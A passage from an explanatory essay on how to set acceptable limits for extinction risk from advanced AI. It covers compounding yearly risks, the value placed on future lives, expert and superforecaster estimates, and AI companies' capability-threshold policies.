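These results are only a rough guide. Regulators chose each of the original limits for a particular activity and its benefits. Advanced AI could cure diseases or reduce other risks of extinction, which a tunnel could not. Koessler and colleagues think AI's benefits may differ so much from those of other industries that its limits need their own cost-benefit analysis.

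### How yearly risks add up

If a catastrophe has the same probability p each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within n years is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For a yearly risk of 1% over 50 years, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The table also gives the expected deaths in the first year among eight billion people:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Expected deaths in the first year |
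|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 8,000 |

To keep the risk over 50 years below 1%, the yearly risk has to stay below about one in 5,000.

The formula suits a danger that recurs every year, like the danger of nuclear war. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes such yearly risks from the risk of a one-time event, such as the creation of a new kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly have a one-time event in mind. If people got through it safely and the danger then ended, applying the formula over 50 years would overstate the total risk. But if many companies build such systems and keep replacing them, the risk may return with every new model.

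The last row of the table shows that limits on individual risk don't account for whether people would die separately or all together. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it each year. British nuclear regulators call that level of risk broadly acceptable, yet it means 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide, about a fifth of the number killed on American roads.

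### Why extinction may count for more than its expected deaths

Someone who counts only expected deaths would be indifferent between 8,000 certain deaths a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everybody dies. Many people reject this equivalence, for different reasons.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time, whereas the second would prevent all future lives.

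AI Impacts shows that counting future people greatly increases the expected loss in Compton's calculation. A risk of three in a million multiplied by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 gives about 7,000 expected deaths. One estimate of the number of future people ranges from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴, which raises the expected loss to at least 30 million lives. Kent more modestly assumed a steady population of ten billion until the Sun consumes the Earth, but this still tightened his limit from one in a quadrillion a year to one in 10²².

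Critics of this reasoning deny that someone who never exists can be a victim. Even people who give weight to future lives may distrust the arithmetic. With 10⁵⁴ possible people, reducing the risk by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth more than saving everyone alive today, so an invented probability could justify almost any sacrifice. I think the estimate is too uncertain to use as a multiplier, but that is no reason to ignore future people.

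It also makes sense to demand a larger safety margin against extinction for a reason that doesn't depend on counting future people. Any estimate of the risk may be wrong. A society that accepts too much risk from cars can tighten its standards after some deaths, but it would discover the same mistake about extinction too late to correct it.

Advanced AI could also save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If, very optimistically, AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough. It is hard to know whether a delay would reduce the risk at all. It might not if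 safety research makes no progress in the meantime or a less careful company takes the lead.

### Whether anybody can know the probability

Experience provides little evidence about the risk of extinction from advanced AI. By RAND's formula for clean records, humanity would have to survive about 3 million years of advanced AI to demonstrate with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below one in a million. The record would also contain no extinctions however large the risk was, because anyone who looks back at it must have survived.

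Physicists assessing the risk from colliders could use the fact that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no comparable natural evidence for AI.

A theoretical calculation can be wrong as well. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, as Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts. They had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. Any very low probability therefore has to allow for mistakes in the calculation itself:

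**chance of catastrophe ≥ chance the calculation is wrong × chance of catastrophe if it is wrong**

If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and in that case a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is at least one in a million, even if the calculation gave one in a quadrillion. It is hard to see how anyone could show that an AI system meets Kent's limit.

Freitas Groff tried to find base rates in other kinds of events, including asteroid impacts. This gives a forecaster a starting point, but the estimate depends on which events seem similar enough to AI.

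Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are opinions. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts received 738 responses, some of them partial, from researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those it contacted. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. A different group was asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Chance may explain some of the gap, since different people answered each question, but the gap suggests that few respondents had a stable number in mind.

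*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a larger survey from 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. People who worry about the subject may be more willing to answer such surveys, and knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world.

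In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Individual estimates differ even more. AI Impacts reports figures of about 1% from two self-described AI optimists, 10% to 20% from the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and near certainty from Yudkowsky if a powerful AI is built with current techniques.

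None of these figures is based on an observed frequency. A weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 5% of such days, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. The three have a stake in the question, since their critics say that their work in AI will destroy the world. Their objection is a good one against a theory that fits every observation until everybody dies. But a confident claim that AI is safe has the same weakness, because we would expect another uneventful year under either view.

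The usual defence of such numbers is that a probability can express a degree of belief, and that people have to act on some belief. The estimates are far apart, but someone who accepts Compton's limit and takes any of them seriously doesn't need to know which is right, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than 1,000 times that limit. Which estimate is right does matter to someone who accepts Aaronson's limit of 2%, because the superforecasters' estimate is below it and the median AI researcher's is above it. No numerical limit will help someone who thinks all the estimates are baseless.

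Biologists once dealt with a similar uncertainty without setting an acceptable probability of disaster. In 1974 a committee asked researchers to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they did. A conference the following year allowed most of the work to resume under strict guidelines, which regulators gradually relaxed as experience accumulated. Paul Berg, who led the committee, later said they had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. AI developers could follow the same course, although competing companies with billions invested would find it harder to stop than a small group of biologists did. This approach also requires that people survive early mistakes, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they would not with superintelligence.

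### What AI companies use instead

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests each new model for the ability. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach for now, because a company can test what a model can do far more reliably than it can estimate how many people the model will harm. Regulators also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues consider this measure useful only for deciding which models need a closer look.

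OpenAI's framework has qualitative levels, including "High" and "Critical". *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The rating led to tighter safeguards, but OpenAI still began releasing the model to selected customers two days after the paper, with the full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), a report on two models' abilities and risks, contains a similar judgement. Anthropic says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This judgement does not include an estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill.

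Koessler and colleagues examined earlier versions of these policies. Their main criticism was that the companies concentrated on whether an ability could cause great harm and mostly ignored how likely that was. The companies may therefore have unknowingly set the threshold for cyberattacks at a much higher level of risk than the one for biological weapons, or the reverse. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described such thresholds as educated guesses, but argued that companies should commit to them anyway, because the companies were not waiting for better analysis before building larger models.

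Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts an added one-in-10,000 chance a year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, and analysts think ten groups a year would attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about one in 100,000. If safeguards block 99% of the groups, the allowable increase for a group that gets through is 100 times larger, or one in 1,000. The company would have to work out which test results correspond to that increase and set its capability threshold there.

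Every number in that calculation is uncertain. If 100 groups try instead of ten, the allowable increase is ten times smaller. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company can choose assumptions that give a low estimate, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They would therefore let risk estimates inform a decision but not determine it, and have regulators check the estimates or ask outside assessors to estimate each step separately. To make the calculation, the company must at least state assumptions that others can dispute.

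Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on acceptable risks well before it began. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits for AI. For now, companies largely set their own limits and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.
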